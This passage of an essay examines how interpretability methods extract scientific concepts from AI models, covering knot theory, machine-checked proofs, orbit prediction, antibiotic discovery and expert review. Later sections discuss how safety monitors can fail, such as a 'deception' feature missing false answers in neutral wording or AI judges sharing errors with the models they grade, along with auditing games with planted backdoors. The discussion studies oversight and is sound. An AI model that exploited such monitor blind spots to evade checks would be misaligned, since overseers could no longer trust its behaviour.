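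3. They trained a second network on those three alone, and it was about as accurate as the first.
4. The mathematicians on the team combined the three into a new quantity, the natural slope.

All three invariants describe a tube around the knot. If someone cut the tube's surface open and flattened it, it would form a parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and the other, μ, circles around it. The team wrote these sides as complex numbers and chose the axes so that λ has only a real part, which leaves three numbers in total. The natural slope measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles:

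slope(*K*) = Re(λ/μ)

A knot's slope is usually close to twice its signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples. The stevedore knot has a λ of 3.93 and a μ of 0.72 + 1.02*i*, which give a slope of about 1.8, while twice its signature is 0. A knot with 12 crossings has a slope of −18.6, and twice its signature is −16.

The team's first conjecture was that the gap between the two numbers is limited by the volume of the space around the knot:

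|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁vol(*K*) + *c*₂

The conjecture was false, even though several large data sets, sampled from different distributions, had supported it. The equivalent in omics would be a false finding that had held up in several independent cohorts.

If three strands of a knot run in the same direction, twisting them together *q* full turns lowers the slope by about 9*q* but lowers twice the signature by only about 8*q*. After 1,000 turns, the gap is therefore about 1,000. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many turns there are, so no choice of *c*₁ and *c*₂ can account for the growing gap. Such knots are rare in random samples, so more data of the same kind would probably not have exposed the error.

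Heavy twisting creates very short loops in the space around the knot. The corrected theorem allows for them with the injectivity radius, inj(*K*), which is roughly half the length of the shortest such loop:

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* vol(*K*) inj(*K*)⁻³

Davies and colleagues proved the theorem for every hyperbolic knot. When the injectivity radius is tiny, the right-hand side is huge, so the theorem allows a large gap. For most knots the radius isn't particularly small, and the team's calculations suggest that a *c* of 0.3 may be enough.

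*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the second network's success decisive evidence that the three invariants contain almost all the information about the signature. This is fair for the knots in the data, but to make a statement about all knots, the team also needed the volume and the injectivity radius, which were not among the three.

The proof establishes that the concept is true, with more certainty than any trial could give a claim about a disease. It would hold even if the attribution had been wrong. The claim that the concept is new is also well supported, because nobody had previously connected the signature with hyperbolic geometry. It is still unknown what the network itself contained. The three invariants clearly mattered to its predictions, but nobody showed that it computed the natural slope or anything like it. People came up with that quantity while trying to make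 sense of a plot.

The same article's second case concerns polynomials that describe certain kinds of symmetry. Here too, attribution led the team to a formula. The team proved one version of it and tested a more general version by computer on about three million cases, without finding an exception. The general version was still a conjecture in 2021, and as with the knots, an untested case can break a pattern that millions of others follow.

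### Proofs that a computer checks before people understand them

People worked out the knot proof themselves, so they understood it by the time they finished. AI systems now write proofs too, and a computer may check one before anyone has followed the argument. A common tool for this is Lean, a proof assistant that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones.

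One example is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture from 2008. It concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data while reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis reduced this question to a statement about polynomials whose inputs are on-off switches. The statement is that if the output of such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one switch must noticeably influence it, however many switches there are.

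PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed Lean's check. Four outside specialists then read it and began to write a shorter version for experts. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) endorsed the result before he understood the proof himself, because Lean had certified it and other experts already understood the argument.

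The gap between checking a proof and understanding it is much wider for the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about how prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalized form of it in 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

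Bugs in Lean's core once allowed people to prove that 0 = 1, and Aaronson wants its remaining weaknesses fixed urgently. But he notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, while several without one had been withdrawn. People still have to check the theorem's statement, including its definitions. If someone had defined "hyperbolic knot" wrongly in Lean's language, Lean could correctly verify a theorem about something else. Checking the definitions takes far less work than checking the proof, since the definitions may fill a few pages and the proof millions of lines.

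A certificate of this kind shows that a theorem is true, however the model found the proof, but it doesn't give anyone a concept. If Lean verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a person who trusts Lean would know that the hypothesis is true but might have no better idea why.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to this in a September 2026 declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but argued that solving problems is a means to the real aim, conceptual understanding, and a stand-in for it. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because people could rarely do it without a new idea, which they then explained, simplified and eventually taught to students.

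In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but said that the standards for understanding, and even for a valid proof, have always changed. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, and no single mathematician can fully absorb it. He thinks groups of mathematicians will interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

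Both sides accept that the theorems are true, but they disagree about how much is missing when nobody can explain them. For someone who wants to learn new concepts, quite a lot is missing. The mathematicians who studied knots already had a concept when they looked for a proof, but those studying the Riemann hypothesis still have to find the concepts behind its proof. Extracting ideas from 17.4 million lines may be as hard as extracting them from a network's activations, but the reader has the great advantage of knowing that the steps are correct.

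### What an equation from a network describes

Outside mathematics, the closest equivalent to a theorem is often an equation. Researchers can look for one with symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas. A program combines variables, constants and operations such as addition, division and cosine into formulas. It keeps those that fit the data well without being too long, then alters them and repeats the process.

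Suppose the force on an object is 12 units at a distance of 1, 3 units at a distance of 2, and 1.33 units at a distance of 3. The formula 12/*r* gives 12, 6 and 4, so it fits only the first value. The formula 12/*r*² fits all three. A long polynomial could also fit them, but the search ranks the shorter formula higher.

To study a trained network, researchers run symbolic regression on the network's outputs instead of on measurements. This is a form of distillation, so the resulting equation describes the network's behaviour but may not match the steps that produce it. Like an SAE, symbolic regression nearly always returns a result, so it needs a control.

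In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied planetary orbits. They simulated planets moving around stars according to Newton's laws and turned the positions into 10 million sequences. They then trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each position from the ones before it. On solar systems the network had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

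Next, they tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. They fine-tuned it, which means they trained it a little further, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They then observed how it generalized, rather than trying to read its activations. If the network had already organized its knowledge around masses, distances and velocities, a small amount of data should have been enough for it to learn the new task.

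The researchers gave the network 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five samples. The search returned a different formula for each sample, and none was close to Newton's law, *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. One formula was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance.

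A second model, trained as a control, received the true masses, positions and velocities as input. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples. So symbolic regression could find the law, and the problem lay in the first network's predictions.

The control, however, had the advantage of receiving the planets' masses directly. The network had little chance of working out most of them. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. The mass shows up mainly as a slight wobble of the star. Jupiter shifts the sun by about 0.005 times the distance between the earth and the sun, but the researchers recorded positions on a grid with a spacing of about 0.014 times that distance. This may explain part of the failure, but not all of it, because three of the five formulas leave out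 the distance to the star, which is visible in every orbit.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 artificial tasks whose answers were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

### Why a model can predict well without the right mechanism

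Posner and colleagues call the orbit study the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. A simpler orbit shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a planet moves in a circle around its star and turns through the same angle θ between observations. If *p* is its position relative to the star, each position follows from the two before it:

*p*₃ = 2cos(θ)*p*₂ − *p*₁

For an angle of 60 degrees, 2cos(θ) is 1, so the next position is the current one minus the previous one. The rule correctly predicts that a planet that moved from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87) will next be at (−0.5, 0.87). A network could estimate θ from the earlier positions and then apply this rule forever. The rule contains no mass or force. It would work just as well in a universe where gravity halved, instead of falling to a quarter, when the distance doubled, because planets could move in circles there too.

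Real orbits are ellipses, so they need a more complicated rule, but it can still be purely geometric. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the paths of planets very precisely without being able to explain them. His rules covered planets, while Newton's laws also cover tides, comets and cannonballs. Someone has to try both on a new task to see this difference, however well they score on the original one.

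Training rewards a network only for distinctions that improve its predictions. Vafa and colleagues saw this in networks that had learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the true one. The network had recovered enough of the board to make legal moves. The cell models may have learned co-expression but little about gene control for the same reason.

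The orbit study is mainly evidence that the network didn't rely on Newtonian quantities when it had to generalize. That matters because a physicist would want a law to generalize. The study doesn't prove that those quantities were absent from the activations, where a probe might have found something that correlates with force.

### When researchers did recover a law

Other researchers have recovered correct laws from networks. Cranmer and colleagues (*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, 2020) trained networks on simulated particles and recovered the force laws used in the simulations. Vafa and colleagues also cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who obtained Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits.

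Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design. Those laws state how a force changes an object's movement, but not how strong gravity is at a given distance. To predict an orbit, the network had to learn a force for each pair of bodies and couldn't use a geometric shortcut like the one for circles. Symbolic regression could then describe the learned force.

The contrast gives some support to Posner and colleagues' view that researchers have to encourage explanatory structure during training, though the comparison isn't clean because the studies also used different data and kinds of network. Lemos and colleagues knew which structure to build in because physicists had known the answer for more than three centuries. But researchers trying to discover the causes of an unfamiliar disease don't know whether those causes act in pairs, in chains or in some other way,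 and building in the wrong structure could produce a neat formula for something that doesn't exist.

Recovering a known law is only a positive control, as is rediscovering binding sites in proteins with an SAE. Cranmer and colleagues also extracted a new formula, which predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. The formula was more accurate than the network it came from on data unlike the training data. This is encouraging, because a formula that only summarized the network's quirks should have done worse. But the data came from a simulation, so the test could show only that the formula holds in the simulated universe.

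An extracted equation is easier to check than most concepts. Anyone can use it without the model, so it avoids the problem of feature 212, which exists in only one dictionary. A physicist can also work out what it implies for cases far from the original data and test those predictions. It is fairly easy to establish whether the equation is new by comparing it with published ones, as long as someone checks whether it is a familiar law in a different algebraic form. But a good fit to the network's outputs doesn't show that the equation is true or that the network used the same steps. The tiny XOR networks showed that several incompatible procedures can give identical outputs.

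### From chemical substructures to antibiotics

An experiment can test an extracted idea that nobody can write as an equation. In 2023, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used explanations of a network's predictions to look for new antibiotics. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (Wong and Collins, 2023) summarizes the work.

The team first measured in the laboratory whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and blood infections, and whether they killed three types of human cell. It then trained networks on the results and used them to predict the effects of about 12 million other compounds. From these, it kept the compounds with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, suitable chemistry and a structure unlike that of known antibiotics.

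For some of the remaining compounds, the team computed a rationale, meaning a part of the molecule that accounts for much of its predicted activity. A search program removes atoms and bonds step by step, and the network scores what is left. If a 30-atom molecule scores 0.6 and a 12-atom fragment of it still scores 0.5, for example, that fragment is the rationale. Promising compounds that share a rationale may belong to one structural class.

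| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Screened in the laboratory | 39,312 |
| Active in that screen | about 510 (1.3%) |
| Scored by the networks | 12,076,365 |
| Left after filtering | 3,646 |
| Given a rationale | 380 |
| Tested in the laboratory | 283 |
| Active compounds with one shared rationale, chosen for detailed study | 2 |

(The number tested comes from the full study, *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*.)

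The two compounds worked against bacteria that resist several existing drugs, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA). One of them also reduced MRSA in two kinds of infected mice. These results would hold even if the network had chosen the compounds for a bad reason, but they don't yet show that either compound is a usable medicine. For example, Wong and Collins mention that researchers still need to predict how such compounds behave when blood serum proteins are present.

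### What the explanation added to the prediction

The networks could have picked out promising compounds without any rationales. The same laboratory had earlier found another antibiotic candidate, halicin, through predictions alone. To judge the rationales, we therefore need to know whether they led to better choices than the scores did.

Wong and Collins report that their approach substantially increased the rate of true discoveries compared with the original screen, in which 1.3 percent of compounds were active. Any useful network should exceed that rate, because its purpose is to choose compounds more likely to be active than random ones. The higher rate is therefore good evidence for the predictions but provides little evidence about the rationales.

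The team could measure how much the rationales contribute by testing pairs of previously untested compounds with equal scores, where only one compound in each pair has a rationale that recurs among the top candidates. If 20 percent of the compounds with a recurring rationale and 10 percent of the others turned out to be active, an experiment with about 200 compounds in each group, small compared with the original screen, would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

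A rationale identifies the part of a molecule that the score depends on, but not what that part does to a bacterium. In Mengaldo's terms, it shows "what" the model used and leaves the "why" to scientists. Wong and Collins describe their models as "mechanism agnostic". *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, therefore gives the rationales too much credit when it calls the approach a significant advance over the discovery of halicin, which it criticizes for lacking a mechanistic explanation. The team learned from laboratory studies that the two compounds disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. The researchers who discovered halicin had reached a similar conclusion about that drug from laboratory studies, without a rationale.

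The rationales probably helped most by grouping separate compounds into a class, which gave chemists a starting point that a score for each compound would not. Chemists who know that two active compounds share a fragment can search for related compounds, or keep the fragment and try to improve the rest of the molecule.

Of the four claims, use has fairly direct support because the network itself scored the fragments, though its score may be unreliable for a fragment unlike any complete molecule in the training data. Newness is reasonably secure because the team had filtered out compounds that resembled known antibiotics. On truth, the experiments show that the two compounds kill bacteria or stop their growth. The more interesting claim, that the shared fragment is the reason, needs a further comparison. A chemist can make one set of compounds that keep the fragment and vary the rest of the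 molecule, and another set that break the fragment and keep the rest. If the first set stays active and the second loses its activity, the network's rationale is also true of the chemistry.

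## What changes when the model knows more than the people checking it?

Chemists can compare those two sets of compounds even if the rationale makes no sense to them. But people who assess a new concept often start by asking an expert whether it is plausible, and this works badly when the model knows more than the expert. The expert may reject a true concept because it contradicts accepted knowledge, or accept a false one because it resembles something in a textbook.

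Suppose researchers extract 100 candidate concepts from a model, and 80 of them sound familiar to a specialist. Half of the familiar ones are true, but only 2 of the 20 unfamiliar ones are. If she accepts only the familiar ones, the share of true concepts on her list rises from 42 to 50 percent, so familiarity is useful evidence. But she also rejects the two true concepts most likely to be new, and finding new concepts is the main reason to study a superhuman model.

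### How well experts judge untested ideas

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed 171 neuroscientists pairs of abstracts from recent articles. In each pair, one abstract was the original and the other was an equally coherent version with a different result. The neuroscientists picked the original 63.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many were still students, but only 66.2 percent of answers from those who rated themselves most expert on the topic were right. Language models averaged 81.4 percent.

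Experts' ratings of an idea are also a poor guide to how it turns out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea for a study in language processing. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Reviewers rated the ideas beforehand on a ten-point scale, and reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the finished projects. The average score for effectiveness fell from 6.0 to 4.1 for the AI ideas but stayed at 4.8 for the human ones. Most of the correlations between scores before and after were weak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the study is better evidence about the reviewers than about current AI.

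Experts often know when their judgement is unreliable. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting experimental results in the natural sciences, experts were right about 20 percent of the time overall. They were right about 80 percent of the time on the questions they considered most predictable, and about 5 percent on those they said would need an experiment. It therefore makes sense to ask an expert whether she believes the concept and whether she could know the answer without an experiment.

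She has even less evidence when she can't recognize a concept. I87, the unnamed pattern in abdominal scans, might be an unknown sign of disease or a trace of how hospitals scan their sickest patients. As with the two wheat farms, further study of the model's internals can't show which it is.

Such concepts may become more common as models improve. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) reports that Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, expected models' concepts to become clearer up to roughly human-level performance, then remain clear but become increasingly alien to people. His evidence came mostly from image classifiers, where better models seemed to have more human-like concepts. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan called this weak evidence because nobody knew in detail how the networks constructed those concepts.

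### Tests that work on a concept nobody can name

Some tests require a person to recognize the concept, and others don't:

| Test | Must someone recognize the concept? |
|---|---|
| Prediction at new sites | No |
| Response to an intervention | No |
| Preregistered forecast | No |
| Naming it from examples | Yes |
| Matching it to a database | Yes, someone must already have recorded it |
| Expert review | Yes |

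Teaching a concept, as in the grandmaster experiment, also requires people to understand it, while a machine-checked proof requires them to understand only the theorem's statement.

Researchers can test I87 at a new hospital without knowing what pattern it detects. They freeze the scan model and its SAE, compute the feature for each patient, and wait to see who falls ill. But a feature that tracks a habit many hospitals share, such as withholding contrast dye from certain patients, would also pass this test, so researchers need to understand hospitals well enough to think of such confounders.

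An intervention can expose such a confounder. If the same patient is scanned with and without dye for medical reasons, researchers can check whether I87 changes. If a randomized trial shows that a drug reverses one of the diseases I87 predicts, they can check whether I87 falls in treated patients, as p-tau217 did in patients who received donanemab. But until researchers work out what the pattern is, they can't deliberately alter it in a patient and watch what happens to the disease. Claims that an unnamed concept causes something are therefore harder to test than claims that it responds to something.

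A preregistered forecast is a prediction that researchers record before anyone sees the outcome. The wheat researcher could use feature 212 to rank five fields from least to most diseased, give the ranking to a colleague, and wait for the harvest. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation:

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of fields, and *d* is the difference between a field's predicted and actual rank. If she swapped the first two fields and the last two, four differences are 1 and the fifth is 0, so the score is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. A random ranking of five fields would score 0.8 or more about once in 15 tries, so she needs more fields.

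In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents this way on 116 tasks from chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Grading the agents did not require anyone to follow their reasoning. In one task, an agent had up to eight hours, a computer and web access to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product they yielded, while the measured yields stayed in a separate grading system. Sixteen tasks came from unpublished experiments, so the agents could not have looked up or memorized the answers. Twelve of the 13 agent configurations beat chance on those tasks. On the public tasks, the best configuration scored 0.478 after an adjustment for difficulty.

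These scores apply to an agent as a whole. To test a single concept, researchers would have to compare forecasts made with and without it.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

When no person can judge a concept, asking several models may not settle whether it is real, because the models can agree with one another and still be wrong. In that benchmark, the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. Tu and colleagues found that the agents relied on the same simple assumptions, such as that more of one property always produces more of another.

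Language models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

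*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated how much this reduces the value of a unanimous verdict. Ten AI judges that all agreed provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. A standard formula explains why. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.205, that is 10/2.85, or about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind helps less and less, because the value can never exceed 1/*r*. Even a thousand of them would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

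The best reason to take agreement between models seriously comes from models of matter. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared the activations of 59 models. Some models received molecules as strings of text and others as atoms in three-dimensional space, yet they placed many of the same molecules close together. Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best model. The paper suggests that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality, which is a reasonable explanation because they all have to account for the same chemistry.

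But their other results show why agreement between models isn't enough. On familiar materials, models of different designs trained on the same data resembled each other more than models of the same design trained on different data. On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models performed poorly but contained almost the same incomplete information. Someone who looked only at their agreement could have wrongly concluded that the models represented these molecules well.

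Similarity scores also need a null baseline. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612, so a high score can come from a shared design alone. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues re-examined the idea that models converge on a shared picture of reality as they grow. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), their correction for chance largely removed the trend from measures of overall similarity but left it in measures of which items are close neighbours. Edamadaka and colleagues relied mainly on a measure of the second kind, so the correction doesn't undermine their main result.

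The value of agreement between models depends on their training data, so a researcher should find out which data sets the models share before counting each model as separate evidence.

### Microscopes and teachers

Part of Olah's answer to the problem of powerful AI was for people to study what a model has learned and use it to make their own decisions, instead of letting the model act for them. This proposal is called microscope AI, a term Olah credited to his colleague Nick Cammarata. Hubinger explains it with the example of Google Translate. People normally use it for its translations, but with good enough tools, they could instead study everything it has learned about language.

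The argument for using a model as a microscope rather than as an agent is largely about safety. An agent takes actions that people may be unable to foresee or reverse, while a microscope only provides ideas. People can test each idea before they act on it, and a true idea remains useful after they switch off the model.

Olah agreed that microscopes would probably not be competitive with agents. Hubinger thought they might be enough for a while if one group had very good tools and a long lead over its rivals. Filan pointed out in his review that Go would be a natural place for the method to work. Strong programs had been public for years, and players had learned a lot from their moves and their estimates of who was winning, but as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside them.

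Studying a model instead of deploying it also protects people only if they test what they learn from it. If farmers start spraying every plant that has a pale stripe, the leaf model's mistake will affect their fields even though nobody deployed the model. Olah compared a network to a telescope, whose flaws become obvious when someone has a better one. There may be no better instrument to compare with a superhuman model, so people have to check what they learn from it against the world.

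*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people let the model teach them. In agentic interpretability, a language model holds a long conversation with a person, keeps track of what that person knows, and adapts its explanations. The idea draws on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard for them to do alone. For example, a chess program that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, and design puzzles to practice it. Researchers could also teach a model new words for its own concepts, so that people could discuss ideas that existing words don't fit.

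This addresses a weakness of fixed explanations. A person can't ask a feature label questions, and a concept far beyond what they know may take twenty intermediate steps to explain. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues also argue that the work is urgent, because people could fall far behind the models while the models are still mostly cooperative.

They acknowledge that the method depends on that cooperation. It may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, so they consider other kinds of interpretability a better fit for high-stakes safety work. The method is also hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of it and no two conversations are alike.

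A model that teaches well can still teach something false. If developers train it to produce explanations that people understand and accept, they reward plausibility, which experts already judge badly. The lesson should therefore end with a test against real outcomes, on cases the model didn't choose.

### Why oversight is harder than discovery

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) doubts that people can understand a large model by tracing what its individual neurons and circuits do, and recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so nobody should expect a paragraph to explain them. A shorter description would leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often lie. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives a reason to keep looking for short descriptions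 anyway. Newton's law of gravitation is valuable because it is so compact, and people can apply it to situations nobody has observed.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different goals. A scientist can benefit from one true regularity even if it explains only a thousandth of what the model does. She can test the regularity on the world, so this holds despite Posner and colleagues' objection that interpretability describes the model and not the world. Someone deciding whether a system is safe has a harder task, because she is judging the model itself and needs to know about the parts she hasn't examined as well as those she has.

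Errors in extracted concepts carry over into decisions based on them. Suppose a hospital approves a pneumonia model because its scores depend on a feature labeled "fluid in the lung". If the feature responds instead to the metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, the hospital has approved the model for a false reason. A monitor that uses the same feature to check the model will report no problem as long as the marker is there. Similarly, a feature labeled "deception" in a language model might respond only to words about lying and stay inactive when the model gives a false answer in neutral language.

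Developers can test their tools on faults they have planted. Hubinger describes an auditing game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example to make it classify images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The game is a positive control for oversight, because success shows that the tools can find faults of that kind, though real faults may be harder to detect.

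Using one AI to judge another brings back the problem of shared errors. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model's answer as correct whenever it matches its own. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and the other 40 questions wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, it scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model gets all 80 right, plus 10 that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those 10 as mistakes but accepts 6 shared errors among the last 10, so the stronger model scores 86 instead of 90, and the measured gap between the two models is 14 points instead of 30.

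Kim, Garg and colleagues found both effects in real models. AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that judges favoured models similar to themselves, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. An AI judge that knows less than the model it assesses therefore has much the same difficulty as a human expert.

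When a general model explains a finding, the explanation may be wrong even if the finding is right. At Duke, two DNA repair genes that the software had never selected made the cisplatin signature look plausible. A language model can write a similarly plausible explanation for almost any list of genes in seconds. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) reports that generating conflicting but plausible hypotheses from the same data set is trivial.

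*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether AI-written explanations improve forecasts. In one part of the study, a language model forecast how planned changes to a program that predicts chemical toxicity would alter the program's AUROC. The model made two independent forecasts from a description of each change, two more with an explanation that an AI had written for that case, and two with an explanation written for another case.

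| Information given | Average difference between the two forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0100 | 0.0206 |
| With the matching explanation | 0.0036 | 0.0204 |
| With a borrowed explanation | 0.0041 | 0.0202 |

The explanations made the forecasts much more consistent but hardly more accurate, and a second forecasting model's error was slightly larger with an explanation. Getting the same confident answer from an AI twice is therefore little evidence that the answer is right. The borrowed explanations came from very similar cases, so we can't tell from the table what a completely wrong explanation would do. In a separate experiment, Ning and colleagues supplied a mechanism they knew to be correct, and the error fell by 2.6 percentage points, so the forecaster could benefit from a good explanation.

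Explanations need a null baseline too. Researchers could give a language model twenty real lists of genes and twenty random ones, ask it to explain each as a sign of the disease, and have specialists rate the explanations without knowing which lists were real. If the ratings are equally high for both, a convincing explanation is no evidence for a finding.

### When agents outrun the laboratory

AI agents can now extract candidate concepts, write explanations and run statistical tests with little human help. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes the result as a selection problem, in which people have plenty of ideas and must choose which ones to test by simulation or experiment.

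Generating more candidates doesn't by itself help a laboratory find more true ones. If 1 percent of 10,000 candidates are true and the laboratory can test 100, a random selection will include one true candidate on average. The average is the same with 20,000 candidates if 1 percent of them are true. To find more, the laboratory would have to test more candidates or select them better than at random.

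Choosing better candidates to test may be the most practical use of interpretability. Suppose a ranking based on a model's internals raises the number of true candidates among the 100 that a laboratory tests from about one to about ten. The laboratory can tolerate many errors in the ranking, because each one uses up an experiment but doesn't become an accepted belief. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* asks researchers to propose precise actions and show that they work, and a ranked list can meet both demands. The laboratory only has to check whether the top candidates succeed more often than those from a simpler ranking, such as one based on ordinary correlations.

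Agents also make the problem of multiple testing worse. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that agents can calculate a p-value automatically but can't decide whether the test was appropriate, large enough or corrected for the number of attempts. Suppose 1,000 agents each lock one false concept and test it once on the same public cohort. At a threshold of 0.05, about 50 will succeed by chance, and each of those 50 can truthfully report a locked model, an independent cohort and a single test. The cohort's owners could instead keep the outcomes private, score each locked concept once, and set the threshold according to the total number of submissions. With 1,000 submissions, a threshold of 0.00005 would keep the chance of even one false success to at most 5%.

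Automated laboratories can relieve part of the shortage. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes self-driving labs, in which machines repeat experiments and measurements, although people usually still decide whether a proposed experiment is feasible and informative. These labs suit chemistry better than medicine, because robots cannot shorten the years it takes to learn whether a healthy person develops dementia. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore predicts that AI will speed up some fields much more than others, with mathematics among the first because computers can easily check proofs.

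It also suggests that human experts could prune the proposals in the meantime. This would avoid many pointless experiments, but it would also bring back the preference for familiar ideas. Laboratories could limit this bias by letting experts reject a candidate only when they feel confident, and by testing a random sample of the rejected candidates to see how often the experts are wrong. In the example with 100 candidates, the specialist rejected 20 strange ones. Another 20 experiments would have tested them all and given the laboratory a good chance of finding the two surprises.
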